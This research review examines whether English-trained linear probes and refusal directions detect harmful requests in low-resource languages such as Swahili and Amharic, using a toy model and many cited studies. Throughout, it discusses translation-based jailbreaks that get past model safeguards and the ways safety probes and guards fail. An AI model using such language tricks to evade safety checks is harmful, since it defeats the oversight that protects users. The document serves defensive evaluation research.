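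Whether a probe catches an untrained variant may depend more on which examples happened to be in its training set when it is trained with logistic regression than when it uses the mean difference. In the toy model, the two methods learn the same direction given enough data, because the noise is equal and independent. In a real model, logistic regression also tilts its weights to reduce interference, as Marks and Tegmark described. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained each probe five times on different parts of the data and compared the two least similar versions. Their cosine similarity was typically 0.82 or 0.84 for the learned weights, depending on the language model, and 0.99 for the mean difference.

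Adding more variants to the training data helps a probe detect untrained variants after merging (Case B) but not before it (Case A). In Case B, a probe trained on n variants gives an untrained one an average score of 16/√(9/n + 16). Recall on that variant rises from 81% with one training variant to 94% with ten, because the separate directions increasingly average out and leave m. In Case A, an untrained variant scores zero however many others are in the training data. The probe also gets worse at detecting the trained variants, since each scores 6/√n. With ten of them, the score is 1.90 and recall is only 33%. A single linear probe is therefore a poor way to cover many variants that the model has not merged.

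### Three faults that can look alike

A low recall on Swahili could come from any of three faults, and each needs a different repair.

In Case A, the probe has no weight on the direction that carries the variant. The AUROC within the variant is close to 0.5, so changing the threshold can't help. A threshold low enough to catch half of the harmful Swahili requests would also flag about half of the harmless Swahili messages. The probe needs new weights, which means training it on Swahili examples or at a layer where the variants have merged.

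With a shifted score, the variant's harmful requests still rank above its harmless messages but fall below the threshold. This produces a high AUROC with low recall, and lowering the threshold for that variant improves recall. How many false alarms this adds depends on whether the harmless messages' scores also fell. If the Case B probe scored every Swahili message 2.32 lower than its English equivalent, harmful requests would average 2.21 and recall would be 45%, as in Case C. But the AUROC would be 0.999, since an equal shift doesn't affect the ranking, and a threshold of about 0.01 would restore 99% recall with 1% false alarms. In Case C, only the harmful requests score lower, so a threshold of 1.28 raises recall to 82% but also raises false alarms to 10%. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, measured downward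 shifts in real models, so the distinction matters in practice.

The AUROC is reliable only if the harmful and harmless messages come from the same variant. Imagine a probe that can't detect harm in Swahili but gives every Swahili message 3 extra points for its unusual spelling. Its AUROC is 0.5 within Swahili, but if a developer compares harmful Swahili requests with harmless English messages, the AUROC is Φ(3/1.41) = 0.98. *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* describes a similar effect in breast scans from two institutions. Cancer was about 30 times as common in one set as in the other, and the model also tended to score that set higher, which inflated the combined AUROC.

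A surface cue is a word or habit of phrasing that correlates with the label in the training data but is not the concept itself. Suppose every harmful request in the training set is a blunt command and no harmless message is. Bluntness adds 4 to the activation along a direction c, and harm adds 3 along m. The average difference between harmful and harmless messages is then 3m + 4c, which has length 5, so blunt harmful requests score (3 × 3 + 4 × 4)/5 = 5 and the probe catches over 99% of them. The same requests worded politely score (3 × 3)/5 = 1.8, and the probe catches 30% of them. Blunt but harmless messages ("Tell me how to bake bread. Now.") score (4 × 4)/5 = 3.2, and the probe flags 81% of them.

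If a developer tested only the polite requests against ordinary harmless messages, the AUROC would be 0.90 and the problem would look like a shifted score. Lowering the threshold would catch more polite requests but flag even more of the blunt harmless ones. A developer can tell these faults apart by staying within a variant that the probe handles well, such as English, and changing the wording of both harmful and harmless messages without changing their meaning. Performance falls if the probe relies on a surface cue.

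Real probes show this pattern. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes for harmful requests flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. Balani and Panda cite work by Schwarz in which a mean-difference probe's AUROC fell from above 0.99 to between 0.59 and 0.69 when the harmless prompts matched the harmful ones in topic and wording.

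### What failed transfer can prove

When a probe trained in English fails in Swahili, the failure alone doesn't prove that the model represents the two languages separately. If the model doesn't understand the Swahili request, neither the Swahili unit nor the merged one becomes active. The request then scores 0 on average and the AUROC is 0.5, as in Case A. A bad translation can have the same result, because the translated request may no longer ask for anything harmful.

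A developer can tell some of these explanations apart by training a second probe on Swahili examples. In Case A, this probe would give harmful Swahili requests an average score of 6 and catch nearly all of them. If the model hasn't understood the requests, no probe can detect the harm, although one might still appear to work by using a surface cue.

Partial understanding is harder to spot. Suppose the model understands half of the harmful Swahili requests as well as in Case B and the other half not at all. Recall is then (89% + 1%)/2 = 45%, the same as in Case C. The AUROC is (0.99 + 0.50)/2 = 0.75, compared with 0.94 in Case C, so the developer can tell the two situations apart only by measuring both recall and AUROC.

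Lower confidence is even weaker evidence of separate representations. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) trains a probe in English, applies it to other languages and treats reduced confidence as a sign of "language specific representational siloing". But in Case B, Swahili requests score one point lower than English ones even though every variant activates the merged unit equally. Confidence would also fall if all Swahili scores shifted down by the same amount.

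Probes can also rank statements in the wrong order. *Represented but misread* (2026) trained probes on simple true and false statements and applied them to negated statements about geography. In two base models (models before any fine-tuning), the probes ranked false statements above true ones. True statements scored on average 1.28 standard deviations lower in one model and 1.43 lower in the other, equivalent to AUROCs of about 0.18 and 0.16 under the toy model's assumptions. Yet other probes could decode the truth of every negated statement from the same models' activations. The original probes had apparently learned to detect whether a city and a country belong together, regardless of the word "not". An AUROC well below 0.5 therefore suggests that the probe is tracking a related feature instead of the concept, not that the activations lack the information.

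The result also depends on the language model. After the model was fine-tuned, probes trained in the same way ranked the negated statements correctly. This fits the hypothesis in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) that transfer across negation depends more on the language model than on the type of probe. But fine-tuning can also make probes transfer less well between variants. Ying and colleagues found that probes trained on other kinds of truth detected sycophantic lying, in which a model changes its answer to agree with the user, with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of two Llama models, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions.

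Ying and colleagues argue that a probe's failure to transfer between variants doesn't show that the model represents them separately. In their main experiments, probes trained on ordinary true and false statements had AUROCs of only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies and on lies in conversations where the user expected false answers. A single probe trained on all the domains did well on every one. They conclude that a general direction exists and that the narrower probes had failed to find it.

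This is a fair caution about interpreting failures, but a probe's success after joint training doesn't prove that the model has merged the variants. In Case A of the toy model, a probe trained on all three variants gives each a score of 3.46, with 87% recall and an AUROC of 0.99. Its direction works for every variant only because it is the sum of three separate directions. Ying and colleagues also raise this possibility. When they changed activations in Llama-3.1-8B along most of the single-domain directions, the model favoured correct answers more strongly, but it favoured them less when they used the general direction. They note that the test used factual questions, which probably gave the single-domain directions an advantage.

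Detecting a variant that was absent from the probe's training data is better evidence of sharing, because it can't happen in Case A unless the variants share a surface cue. To show that a model has separate units, researchers need to find and change them. Lindsey and colleagues did this when they switched on the feature for making a bomb, which activated the general harm features.

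## What do safety failures in low-resource languages show about detection?

If a model fails to merge the variants of a concept, the failure is most likely to appear in low-resource languages, which have little text in its training data. Researchers have known since 2023 that models answer some harmful requests in these languages that they refuse in English. Aziz and colleagues note a common explanation, that models represent harm only weakly in these languages, which would leave a probe little to detect. But most of this evidence comes from counting refusals and unsafe answers, and a model can give an unsafe answer even when its activations contain plenty of information about harm.

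### How often translation turns a safe answer into an unsafe one

*Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023) found that translating harmful requests into low-resource languages got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time, compared with under 15% for high-resource languages. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues cite this as early evidence in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026).

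*Global Security Blind Spots* (Migone, 2026) tested ten widely used models in English and 78 low-resource languages. It counted a bypass only when the model had answered the English version of the request safely, and mean bypass rates ranged from 21.9% to 44.4%. Migone is listed as vice-president of research at Welo Data (2026), which sells multilingual evaluations and so has a commercial interest in such gaps. Welo Data's *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025) appears to describe the same data. In that publication, the requests came from public benchmarks and were machine-translated with a commercial tool and some human checks, and an automated grader scored more than 210,000 responses.

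Counting only requests that the model answers safely in English separates the effect of translation from failures the model already had. Suppose a model answers 30 of 100 harmful requests unsafely in English and 40 in Swahili. These totals don't show how many safe answers became unsafe. If the 30 requests answered unsafely in English are also answered unsafely in Swahili, then 10 of the 70 safe answers became unsafe, or 14%. If only 15 of those 30 are, then 25 of the 70 became unsafe, or 36%.

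This measure can count random variation in a model's answers as an effect of translation. If a model had a 20% chance of answering any harmful request unsafely, whatever the language, its bypass rate would be 20% even though translation had no effect. Repeating the requests in English would give the same rate. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent Llama 2, a small older model, 50 harmful requests in English 100 times each. By their strictest measure, half the requests produced at least one unsafe answer. If every request were equally likely to produce one, the chance would be about 0.7% per attempt. That is far too low to explain Migone's rates, but other models may vary more.

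Conditioning on English also makes it hard to rank models. Migone compared three ways of applying the condition, all meant to estimate the same quantity from the same responses, and nine of the ten models changed rank. For example, suppose model A answers 90 of 100 English requests safely but fails 27 of those in translation (30%), while model B answers 50 safely and fails 14 of those in translation (28%). B looks slightly better. But on the 45 requests that both answered safely in English, A might fail 9 in translation (20%) and B 13 (29%). A's first figure included many hard requests that B's left out because B had already failed them in English.

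Some current models do much better than these averages. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports results for eight open models. In one language, translated requests succeeded 0.3% of the time against one model and 25.8% against another. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B and found no unsafe answers to 75 requests in English, but 35 unsafe answers to 375 requests (9.3%) in five other languages. The 9.3% rate is well below the 2023 figure for GPT-4. This is consistent with two more years of multilingual safety training, but the two tests used different models and requests.

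### When English is the weaker language

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) covered fewer languages but collected many more answers. The researchers sent 315 requests to 61 configurations of commercial models, ten times in each of ten languages, which produced 1.9 million responses in total. A configuration is a model with particular settings for how randomly it chooses words, and the 61 came from only 16 base models.

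To separate the causes of failure, they borrowed item response theory from educational testing, which estimates pupils' ability and questions' difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Here each configuration is a pupil, and a safe response counts as a right answer. Ability consists of the configuration's overall robustness, plus an adjustment for how well it does in the language in question. Difficulty has three parts:

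- how hard the request is to handle safely in English
- how much harder the language makes requests in general
- a gap specific to that request in that language.

The chance of a safe response is the sigmoid of k × (ability − difficulty), where k reflects how sharply the request separates safer configurations from less safe ones. Suppose k is 1, a configuration has an ability of 3 in both English and Swahili, and a request has a difficulty of 1 in English. The difference is 2, so the chance of a safe response in English is 88%. If Swahili adds 0.5 to the difficulty of every request and another 1.5 to this one (its specific gap), the difference falls to 0 and the chance to 50%.

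The data alone aren't enough to tell whether a failure comes from the language or the request, so the method needs assumptions. Zhang and colleagues fixed the scale using 40 requests that behaved similarly in every language. They also assumed that most request-specific gaps are close to zero unless the data clearly show otherwise. When they left a language out of the fitting, the method still predicted which responses in that language would be safe, with an AUROC of 0.875.

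They found that 22 of the 61 configurations were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages. Twenty of those 22 are all the configurations from two model families, so the results aren't independent. On a second benchmark, 22 of 53 configurations were more vulnerable in English, and they came from a partly different set of families.

A model could appear safer in Swahili only because it doesn't understand the request. Zhang and colleagues checked this for the model family that contributed most of the reversals by having another model read the responses. Only 2.2% showed incomprehension, and after correcting for it, English was still six to nine percentage points worse. They also examined 300 requests and responses by hand and found cases where a model complied in detail in English but briefly refused in a low-resource language. They have no explanation of the mechanism, but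 when a model refuses a request in Swahili and complies in English, poorer understanding of English is unlikely to be the reason. The English failures more likely come from how the developer trained the model to respond.

Migone's results don't contradict this finding, because a bypass rate counts only the answers that became unsafe after translation, so it can't show that a model is safer in the other language. Suppose a model answers 20 of 100 requests unsafely in English and 12 in Swahili, and four of those 12 had safe answers in English. The model is safer in Swahili, but its bypass rate is four out of the 80 requests it answered safely in English, or 5%.

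The request-specific gaps are more relevant to merging. In the two languages with the least training text, 34% and 44% of requests were harder than in English even after allowing for the language's general difficulty, compared with 17–27% in the other seven. The largest gaps more often involved physical harms, such as theft and weapons, than abstract ones, such as discrimination. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier findings that models' representations of physical concepts align less well across languages. A probe for harmful requests could therefore detect some harms in Swahili and miss others, although the gap in behaviour could also arise after the model has recognised the harm.

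Zhang and colleagues also found that configurations which refused one kind of harm usually refused the others, and they infer that models refuse different harms mainly through a shared mechanism. The data don't support this inference, because comparing responses across models can't show how the units inside any one model connect. The same pattern could arise because some developers train more thoroughly than others against every kind of harm, even if each model handled weapons and hacking through separate units.

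### How much is bad translation?

Both studies depend on translations, and a failed translation can look like a failure of the model. Machine translation sometimes degenerates, for example into repetition or meaningless text, and it tends to be worst in the languages that other models also handle worst. A language may therefore rank as more dangerous because of the model, the translation system or both. Migone found that bypasses were concentrated in certain language families across most models, but that this shared ordering was confounded with degenerate translations. After every control, the models still differed in how the languages ranked. This is plausible because the models received the same translations, although they may respond differently to a broken one.

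A fluent translation can lose the harmful part of a request, so checking its general quality isn't enough. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) raises this problem with a widely used automatic quality score and relies on native speakers to check whether the harm survives. Zhang and colleagues found six severe mistranslations among the requests with the largest gaps, including one that changed hot-wiring a car to warming it. Native speakers also found notable or more serious problems in 11% of the 945 translations they rated, in a dataset that was supposed to contain native translations.

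Such errors don't seem to explain most of the gap. In Zhang and colleagues' data, translation quality accounted for only about 1% of the variation in the request-specific gaps. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Pro to audit translations of harmful requests, with 296 in each of four lower-resource languages. Between 74.0% and 96.6% of the translations fully preserved meaning and harmful intent, and between 93.6% and 100% preserved at least the intent. Even after the researchers excluded every translation that any judge considered inadequate, models still called tools for harmful requests at different rates in different languages.

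A good translation can also change how harmful a request seems. Native speakers examined 30 of Zhang and colleagues' translations that had perfect quality ratings but extreme gaps, and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12, such as a reference to an American institution or wording that seemed less threatening in the other language.

Translation errors also limit a probe's measured recall. If 6.4% of harmful English requests lost their harmful intent when translated into Swahili but kept their "harmful" label, a probe that correctly did not flag them would score at most 93.6%.

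### Unrecognised, ignored or misunderstood

Even with a perfect translation, a model might answer a harmful request for any of three reasons. It may understand the request but not represent it as harmful, so nothing triggers a refusal. It may represent the harm but still not refuse. Or it may misunderstand the request and answer something else. Aziz and colleagues point out that an observer can't tell the first two apart by the model's behaviour. *Minionese* (2026) also treats detecting harm and activating a refusal as separate stages.

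Aziz and colleagues measured refusals in 23 languages, counting a language as low-resource if it makes up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. Across three open models, the refusal rate for harmful requests was 87.9% in high-resource languages but 43.9% in low-resource ones. The models refused only 9.8% of harmless requests in the low-resource languages, so they treated harmful and harmless requests differently. But these figures don't show how often the models recognised a request as harmful and still didn't refuse it.

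A model that doesn't refuse a harmful request doesn't always give a harmful answer. Llama-3.1-8B refused only 32.5% of harmful requests in the low-resource languages that Aziz and colleagues tested, so it didn't refuse about two-thirds of them. Yet *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* classed only 9.3% of the same model's non-English answers as unsafe. The two studies used different requests and only some of the same languages, but the large difference suggests that they measured different things.

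Nguyen and colleagues applied three definitions of failure to low-resource-language tests on three small models and got very different failure rates. A check for refusal phrases counted 96.0% of the attempts as successful, a trained classifier counted 62.7%, and a language model that judged whether the answer was specific and convincing counted 2.7%. The researchers read 50 of the responses from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. The phrase check counted these as safety failures because they contained no refusal.

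Misunderstanding can also make a model look safer than it is. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) found that several models seemed safer in an African language than in English, and attributed this to low comprehension rather than better safety training. *The Language Barrier* (2024) had earlier reported that GPT-4 gave relevant responses in about 80% of cases in low-resource languages, compared with almost 100% in high-resource ones.

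*Same Outcome, Different Evidence* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured understanding and harm separately. It gave six models the same 105 harmful tasks in several disguises, including low-resource languages, a cipher and formal logic, and recorded how often the responses addressed the intended task, whether by refusing or by helping. One model gave harmful help in 2.9% of cases under each of two disguises, but it addressed the intended task in 15.2% of cases under one and 96.2% under the other. Only the result under the second disguise is good evidence that the model handles such requests safely.

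A model can understand a harmful request and still not refuse it. When Jiang and colleagues rewrote compressed requests in clearer English, all six models engaged with the intended task 15 to 41 percentage points more often, but harmful answers increased in only some of them. When requests were written in formal logic, several models usually understood the task and still often helped, so misunderstanding wasn't the main cause of those failures. These results don't show whether the models recognised the harm, because a model can identify what a user wants without representing it as dangerous.

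A refusal doesn't prove that the model recognised the harm. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) tested harmful requests inside long role-play scenarios and found that refusals rose in several languages after translation, by as much as 41 percentage points. Answers that weren't refusals also became less harmful. The study suggests that this happened because the models were worse at following the scenario, not because they were safer. It also notes that a fixed length limit cut off more of the non-English answers, which would have made them seem less harmful.

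### Why a refusal rate is not a probe's recall

Refusal is the last of several steps, and a probe reads activations from an earlier one. In a simple account, a model refuses a harmful request only if it understands the request, recognises the harm and then acts on it, so the refusal rate is the product of the success rates of these three steps. Each set of made-up figures below gives a refusal rate of 44%, about the same as Aziz and colleagues' average for low-resource languages. The last column shows the maximum recall of a probe that can detect only the requests the model recognises as harmful.

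| Main fault | Understands | Recognises harm, if it understands | Refuses, if it recognises harm | Refusal rate | Highest possible recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't act | 95% | 95% | 49% | 44% | 90% |
| Doesn't recognise | 95% | 49% | 95% | 44% | 47% |
| Doesn't understand | 49% | 95% | 95% | 44% | 47% |

A probe could flag 90% of the harmful requests in the first case but only 47% in the other two. Many real failures may resemble the first case, since Aziz and colleagues found that activations often still separate harmful from harmless requests when the model doesn't refuse. But 90% is the most a probe could flag, and one trained in English might flag fewer because it has no weight on the Swahili direction or its threshold is too high for Swahili scores.

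The second and third cases limit detection equally, but their consequences differ greatly. A missed flag does less damage when the model doesn't understand the request, because it usually can't give much help. If the model understands the request but doesn't recognise the harm, it can help fully, and a probe on its activations may miss the harm too.

Measuring detection directly can give very different results from counting refusals. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) tested guards, which are separate models that check the behaviour of AI agents. Averaged over five small general-purpose guards, translation lowered recall by 0.7 percentage points in high-resource languages and 0.9 in low-resource ones. In the low-resource languages, it also raised the false-alarm rate by 0.9 points. The worst of the five guards lost 5.5 points of recall in low-resource languages. These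 losses are much smaller than the 44-point fall in refusals that Aziz and colleagues measured, although the guards had a different task and the low-resource group contained only Swahili and Amharic. The guards also read text instead of another model's activations, so we can't infer from their results how well a probe would do.

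## Do probes trained in English work in other languages?

Two studies from 2026 seem to conflict. Aziz and colleagues found that a direction learned from high-resource languages still separates harmful from harmless requests in Swahili, Amharic and four other low-resource languages. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, by Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, found that the English direction for harm mostly disappears in Swahili, Amharic, Hausa and Twi, a language of Ghana. Both studies tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, so the choice of model can't explain the conflict. It more likely comes from the harmless messages each study used for comparison, which may have made transfer look too good in one study and too poor in the other.

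### A direction pooled from ten languages

Aziz and colleagues started from PolyRefuse, a dataset that Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*. Its harmful requests, such as one to write a defamatory article, come from safety benchmarks, and its harmless requests come from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. Aziz and colleagues used Google Translate to extend the dataset to 23 languages (ten high-resource, seven medium-resource and six low-resource), so every language has the same requests.

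They then built a mean-difference probe at every layer from the final-token activations of requests in the ten high-resource languages. They kept the layer whose direction most influenced refusals, which was layer 15 in Qwen2.5, 20 in Gemma-2-9B and 10 in Llama-3.1. They scored 572 harmful and 500 harmless test requests in each language and calculated each language's AUROC separately.

Most languages had an AUROC above 0.85, and even the weakest low-resource results were far above 0.5. In Amharic, for example, Qwen2.5 refused 4.4% of harmful requests and 5.4% of harmless ones, so its refusals didn't show that it could tell them apart, but its activations still separated the two groups. Aziz and colleagues conclude that a complete lack of information about harm can't explain many of the failures in low-resource languages. Their title makes the stronger claim that these are "not representation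 failures", but they accept that some languages may need better representations because harmful and harmless requests are poorly separated.

They also found that, in all three models, harmful requests scored lower on average in low-resource languages. Because of this shift, fewer harmful requests reach a threshold set on high-resource languages. In a separate experiment, resetting the threshold with a few examples from the target language often helped.

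The threshold is probably not the only problem, though. If only the harmful scores fall, as in Case C of the toy model, lowering the threshold to catch them also causes more false alarms. Under the toy model's assumptions, with the threshold set to give a 1% false-alarm rate in the new language, an AUROC of 0.85 corresponds to a recall of only 19%, and an AUROC of 0.95 to 50%. A direction can therefore transfer well by research standards and still be a poor monitor.

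### How much of the English direction remains

Oppong and colleagues used Do-Not-Answer, a set of questions that a model should decline or handle with care. They translated the questions with Google Translate, and native speakers corrected the results, which the study calls literal translations. The same speakers then rewrote each one the way people in their community would say it. In one Swahili question about opening a fake bank account, the literal version uses "bandia" for "fake" and the localised version uses "feki", a borrowing from English. If the English direction worked on literal translations but not on localised ones, the failure would be due more to culture and phrasing than to the language.

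For each language, they computed the mean difference between harmful and harmless prompts. Call it r_en in English and r_sw in Swahili. The retained component measures how much of the English difference also appears in Swahili:

retained component = 100% × (r_en · r_sw) / (r_en · r_en)

The retained component is 100% if the two differences are identical, 0% if they are orthogonal, and negative if they point in partly opposite directions. In the toy model, the English difference after merging is 3u1 + 4m and the Swahili difference is 3u3 + 4m. Their dot product is 16 and the squared length of the English difference is 25, so the retained component is 16/25, or 64%. Before merging, it is 0%.

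The measure also has a direct meaning for a probe. If a developer trains a mean-difference probe in English and applies it to Swahili, the retained component is the gap between the average harmful and harmless scores in Swahili, as a share of the same gap in English. Oppong and colleagues report these values at layer 16 for the literal translations:

| Model | Amharic | Hausa | Swahili | Twi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
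| Mistral-7B | 2.1% | −0.6% | −7.4% | 3.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −7.4% | −1.6% | 27.3% | 5.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.2% | 1.0% | −1.1% | 8.6% |

Only the value for Swahili in Llama is above 10%, and half of the values are negative. Taken at face value, the table shows a missing direction in nearly every pairing. The study also included a fourth model, AfriqueQwen, but only to compare plots of the activations. Its developers had trained it further on African languages.

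Localising the prompts changed the retained component by at most about three percentage points, so phrasing doesn't explain the low values. Within each language, the differences computed from literal and localised prompts were almost parallel, with cosines of 0.95 to 0.996. Oppong and colleagues take this as a sign that the two versions mean nearly the same thing to the model, but some of the similarity is automatic because they subtracted the same harmless average from both.

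They also applied a logistic regression probe trained in English to the other languages at each layer. The probe separated safe from unsafe English prompts almost perfectly. On harmful prompts in Hausa and Twi, it often gave a low probability of harm, with isolated rises in late layers. It gave higher probabilities for Amharic in some settings, particularly in Qwen2.5 and Mistral, and for Swahili in Llama, where the probability rose in later layers.

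These confidence scores are hard to interpret because the study doesn't report how the probe scored harmless prompts in the same languages. The probe also gave fairly high confidence scores to harmful Swahili prompts in Mistral, where the retained component is negative. It may have detected something harmful that the mean difference missed, or it may score Swahili text highly in general. An AUROC within each language would have distinguished these possibilities.

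Some of the failures may come from poor understanding of the language rather than from how the model represents harm. Native speakers who read the models' answers found weak understanding in several languages. Qwen2.5 answered one Twi question in French, saying the question seemed to be in Wolof. The study mainly argues that models understand these requests but don't connect them to their safety training. This argument relies on a Swahili answer from Mistral, which the main text describes as proof that the model clearly understood the request. However, a note in the appendix says that the model failed to understand one version and had only a limited grasp of the other.

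### Why the two studies disagree

The difference in training languages can't be the main reason for the conflict, although training on ten languages should produce a better probe than training on English alone, as in the toy model after merging. Balani and Panda trained a logistic regression probe on Qwen2.5 in English only, using harmful requests from one of the benchmarks in PolyRefuse and harmless ones from Alpaca. The probe had an AUROC of 0.991 in Swahili and 0.977 in Amharic.

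The choice of layer doesn't explain the results for Qwen2.5 either, because Aziz and colleagues used layer 15 and Oppong and colleagues used layer 16. The layers are further apart in Llama, at 10 and 16. Wang and colleagues found that the directions of different languages were most alike around layer 12 of that model, so using layer 16 may have lowered the retained components somewhat.

The studies also used different metrics, one measuring ranking and the other something closer to an angle. These can give very different results. If harmful English requests score 10 standard deviations above harmless messages on average, and 27% of that gap remains in Swahili, the AUROC is still 0.97. Even if only 8.6% remains, it is 0.73. A small retained component is therefore compatible with useful transfer, but a negative one nearly rules it out, because the average harmful request then scores below the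 average harmless message. Under the same assumptions, the −1.1% for Swahili in Qwen2.5 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.47, far below the 0.991 that Balani and Panda measured in the same model.

The remaining difference is in the prompts. Aziz and colleagues translated one set of harmless requests into every language, whereas Oppong and colleagues took their harmless requests from unrelated datasets, with one for English, another for Twi, and others for Amharic, Hausa and Swahili. In Oppong and colleagues' study, the difference between the harmful and harmless averages therefore also reflects other differences between the datasets, such as length, topic or whether the text is a question, which vary by language.

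For example, suppose harm adds 4 to the activation along m in both English and Swahili. In English, the harmful prompts also happen to be 6 higher than the harmless ones along a direction c, which represents short questions. In Swahili, the harmless prompts are shorter questions than the harmful ones, so the harmful ones are 3 lower along c. The difference between harmful and harmless prompts is then 4m + 6c in English and 4m − 3c in Swahili. The retained component is (16 − 18)/52, or about −4%, which makes it look as if nothing carries over, even though the model represents harm identically in both languages.

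Translating the same harmless prompts into every language can cause the opposite error. Suppose the model doesn't represent harm in Swahili at all, but the Swahili prompts differ along c just as the English ones do. The Swahili difference is then 6c, and the retained component is 36/52, or 69%. The English probe has an AUROC above 0.99 in Swahili because it detects a surface cue that survives translation rather than harm.

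The harmful prompts differ too. PolyRefuse contains many plain requests for something dangerous, while some of the questions in Do-Not-Answer are only risky to answer. Examples include whether a business can sue a competitor for defamation and a request for the model to prescribe antidepressants. An average over such questions probably reflects harmfulness less and their other shared features more.

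The studies support only part of this explanation. Balani and Panda's results show that training in English alone is enough for high AUROCs on translated prompts. Wang and colleagues found that the directions for translated prompts were close to parallel, even in Yoruba, so measuring angles does not always show low similarity. But none of these studies changed only the harmless prompts, so it is still a conjecture that those prompts account for the conflict.

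### Does topic inflate the AUROC?

A probe could score well on PolyRefuse by recognising the style of a safety benchmark. Balani and Panda found that prompt length alone separates their similar English sets with an AUROC of 0.69. They also repeated the test on Aya-Expanse-8B, a 32-layer multilingual model. They chose layer 3 because the probe did best in English there, and it transferred to Swahili with an AUROC of 0.98. Lindsey and colleagues found that the earliest layers are highly specific to one language, so the transfer at layer 3 is more likely to come from something simple, such as length or format, than from a shared concept of harm.

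Balani and Panda trained and tested new probes on XSTest to make surface cues less useful. This benchmark contrasts unsafe requests with safe ones worded to look unsafe, such as "How do I kill a Python process?" The table compares the results for Qwen2.5 with those of the other two studies.

| Test on Qwen2.5-7B | Training language | Layer | Harmless prompts | Swahili | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
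| Aziz and colleagues | Ten high-resource languages | 15 | Everyday instructions, translated | AUROC far above 0.5 | AUROC far above 0.5 |
| Balani and Panda, easy | English | 13 | Everyday instructions, translated | AUROC 0.991 | AUROC 0.977 |
| Balani and Panda, look-alike | English | 23 | Safe requests that look unsafe, translated | AUROC 0.786 | AUROC 0.561 |
| Oppong and colleagues | English | 16 | Different datasets in each language | Retains −1.1% | Retains −1.2% |

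On the look-alike prompts, the English probe still had an AUROC of 0.997 in English and 0.993 in French. It fell to 0.931 in Hindi, 0.791 in Telugu, and 0.561 in Amharic, where the 95% confidence interval includes 0.5. The pattern in Aya-Expanse was similar. Balani and Panda conclude that the representation of harm itself gets weaker in low-resource languages, and that Aziz and colleagues saw good transfer only because their harmless prompts were easy.

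The experiment supports the warning about easy prompts better than it supports the claim about representations, because several things changed at once. Both the harmful and the harmless prompts were different, Balani and Panda trained a separate probe for each condition, and the probed layer changed from 13 to 23 out of 28. Late layers are more specific to one language, so the change of layer may explain some of the drop. Testing the original probe on the look-alike prompts at the same layer would have shown more directly whether it had learned a surface cue.

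Translation could also cause more problems for these prompts than for ordinary ones. The safety of "kill a Python process" depends on an English idiom, and a literal translation might be nonsense or sound violent. Balani and Panda checked translation quality by translating the prompts back into English and measuring how closely the characters matched the originals. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese all scored about 68 out of 100, but the AUROC fell by 0.208 in Telugu, 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese. This is good evidence that general translation quality isn't the cause, but weaker evidence about idioms, because one mistranslated word can reverse a prompt's label while hardly changing the character overlap.

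They also tested whether the model's tokeniser, which splits text into tokens, could explain the loss in AUROC. For each English word, Qwen2.5 uses about one token in the Mandarin prompts, five in the Amharic and eight in the Telugu. Splitting words so finely might weaken the signal that reaches the last token. Languages with more tokens per English word tended to lose more AUROC. But Hindi takes slightly more tokens than Amharic and lost only 0.069, and nine languages are too few to separate the effect of the tokeniser from that of scarce training data.

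A uniform shift in the probe's scores wouldn't lower AUROC within a language, so it can't fully explain the drops in Amharic and Swahili. The remaining explanations are that the direction the probe uses is missing in these languages, that the model understands them poorly, or that the prompts were badly translated. A probe trained on the same look-alike prompts in Swahili would help to tell these apart, but Balani and Panda didn't train one.

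### Angles and clusters

Wang and colleagues compared what they call refusal directions across the 14 languages in PolyRefuse and found them nearly parallel in Llama-3.1, Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2. They calculated these directions in the same way as a mean-difference probe for harm. If the result holds generally, an English probe has weight on the right direction in every language, and a miss must come from a weak signal or a shifted score.

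Wang and colleagues have little evidence about low-resource languages, since Yoruba is the only language in their dataset that clearly counts as one. Before calculating each direction, they also removed the harmful requests that the model was not inclined to refuse. The models answered most harmful requests in Yoruba, so the Yoruba direction represents only the minority that the models handled most as they would in English, while a monitor also has to catch the rest.

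In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, using the larger Qwen2.5-14B. The Belarusian direction was close to the English one, but those for Bashkir, Tajik and Yoruba diverged substantially. At layer 30, the cosine between the Bashkir and English directions was about −0.01. This is surprising because Ivanova also translated one set of prompts into each language, so even the difference in topic between harmful and harmless prompts should have produced some alignment. The model may understand too little Bashkir to represent that difference. The direction may also be noisy. Ivanova followed the procedure of Wang and colleagues, which removes requests the model isn't inclined to refuse, and this could leave few examples in a language where the model rarely refuses.

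Bashkir aligned better with English at layers 35 to 40, and Tajik at layers 20 to 25. A direction missing at one layer may therefore be present at another, and a probe that reads only one layer, chosen for English, could miss it. This result comes from one model, and Ivanova relied mainly on knowledge of Russian and Turkish to check the Bashkir translations, so it needs to be repeated with native speakers.

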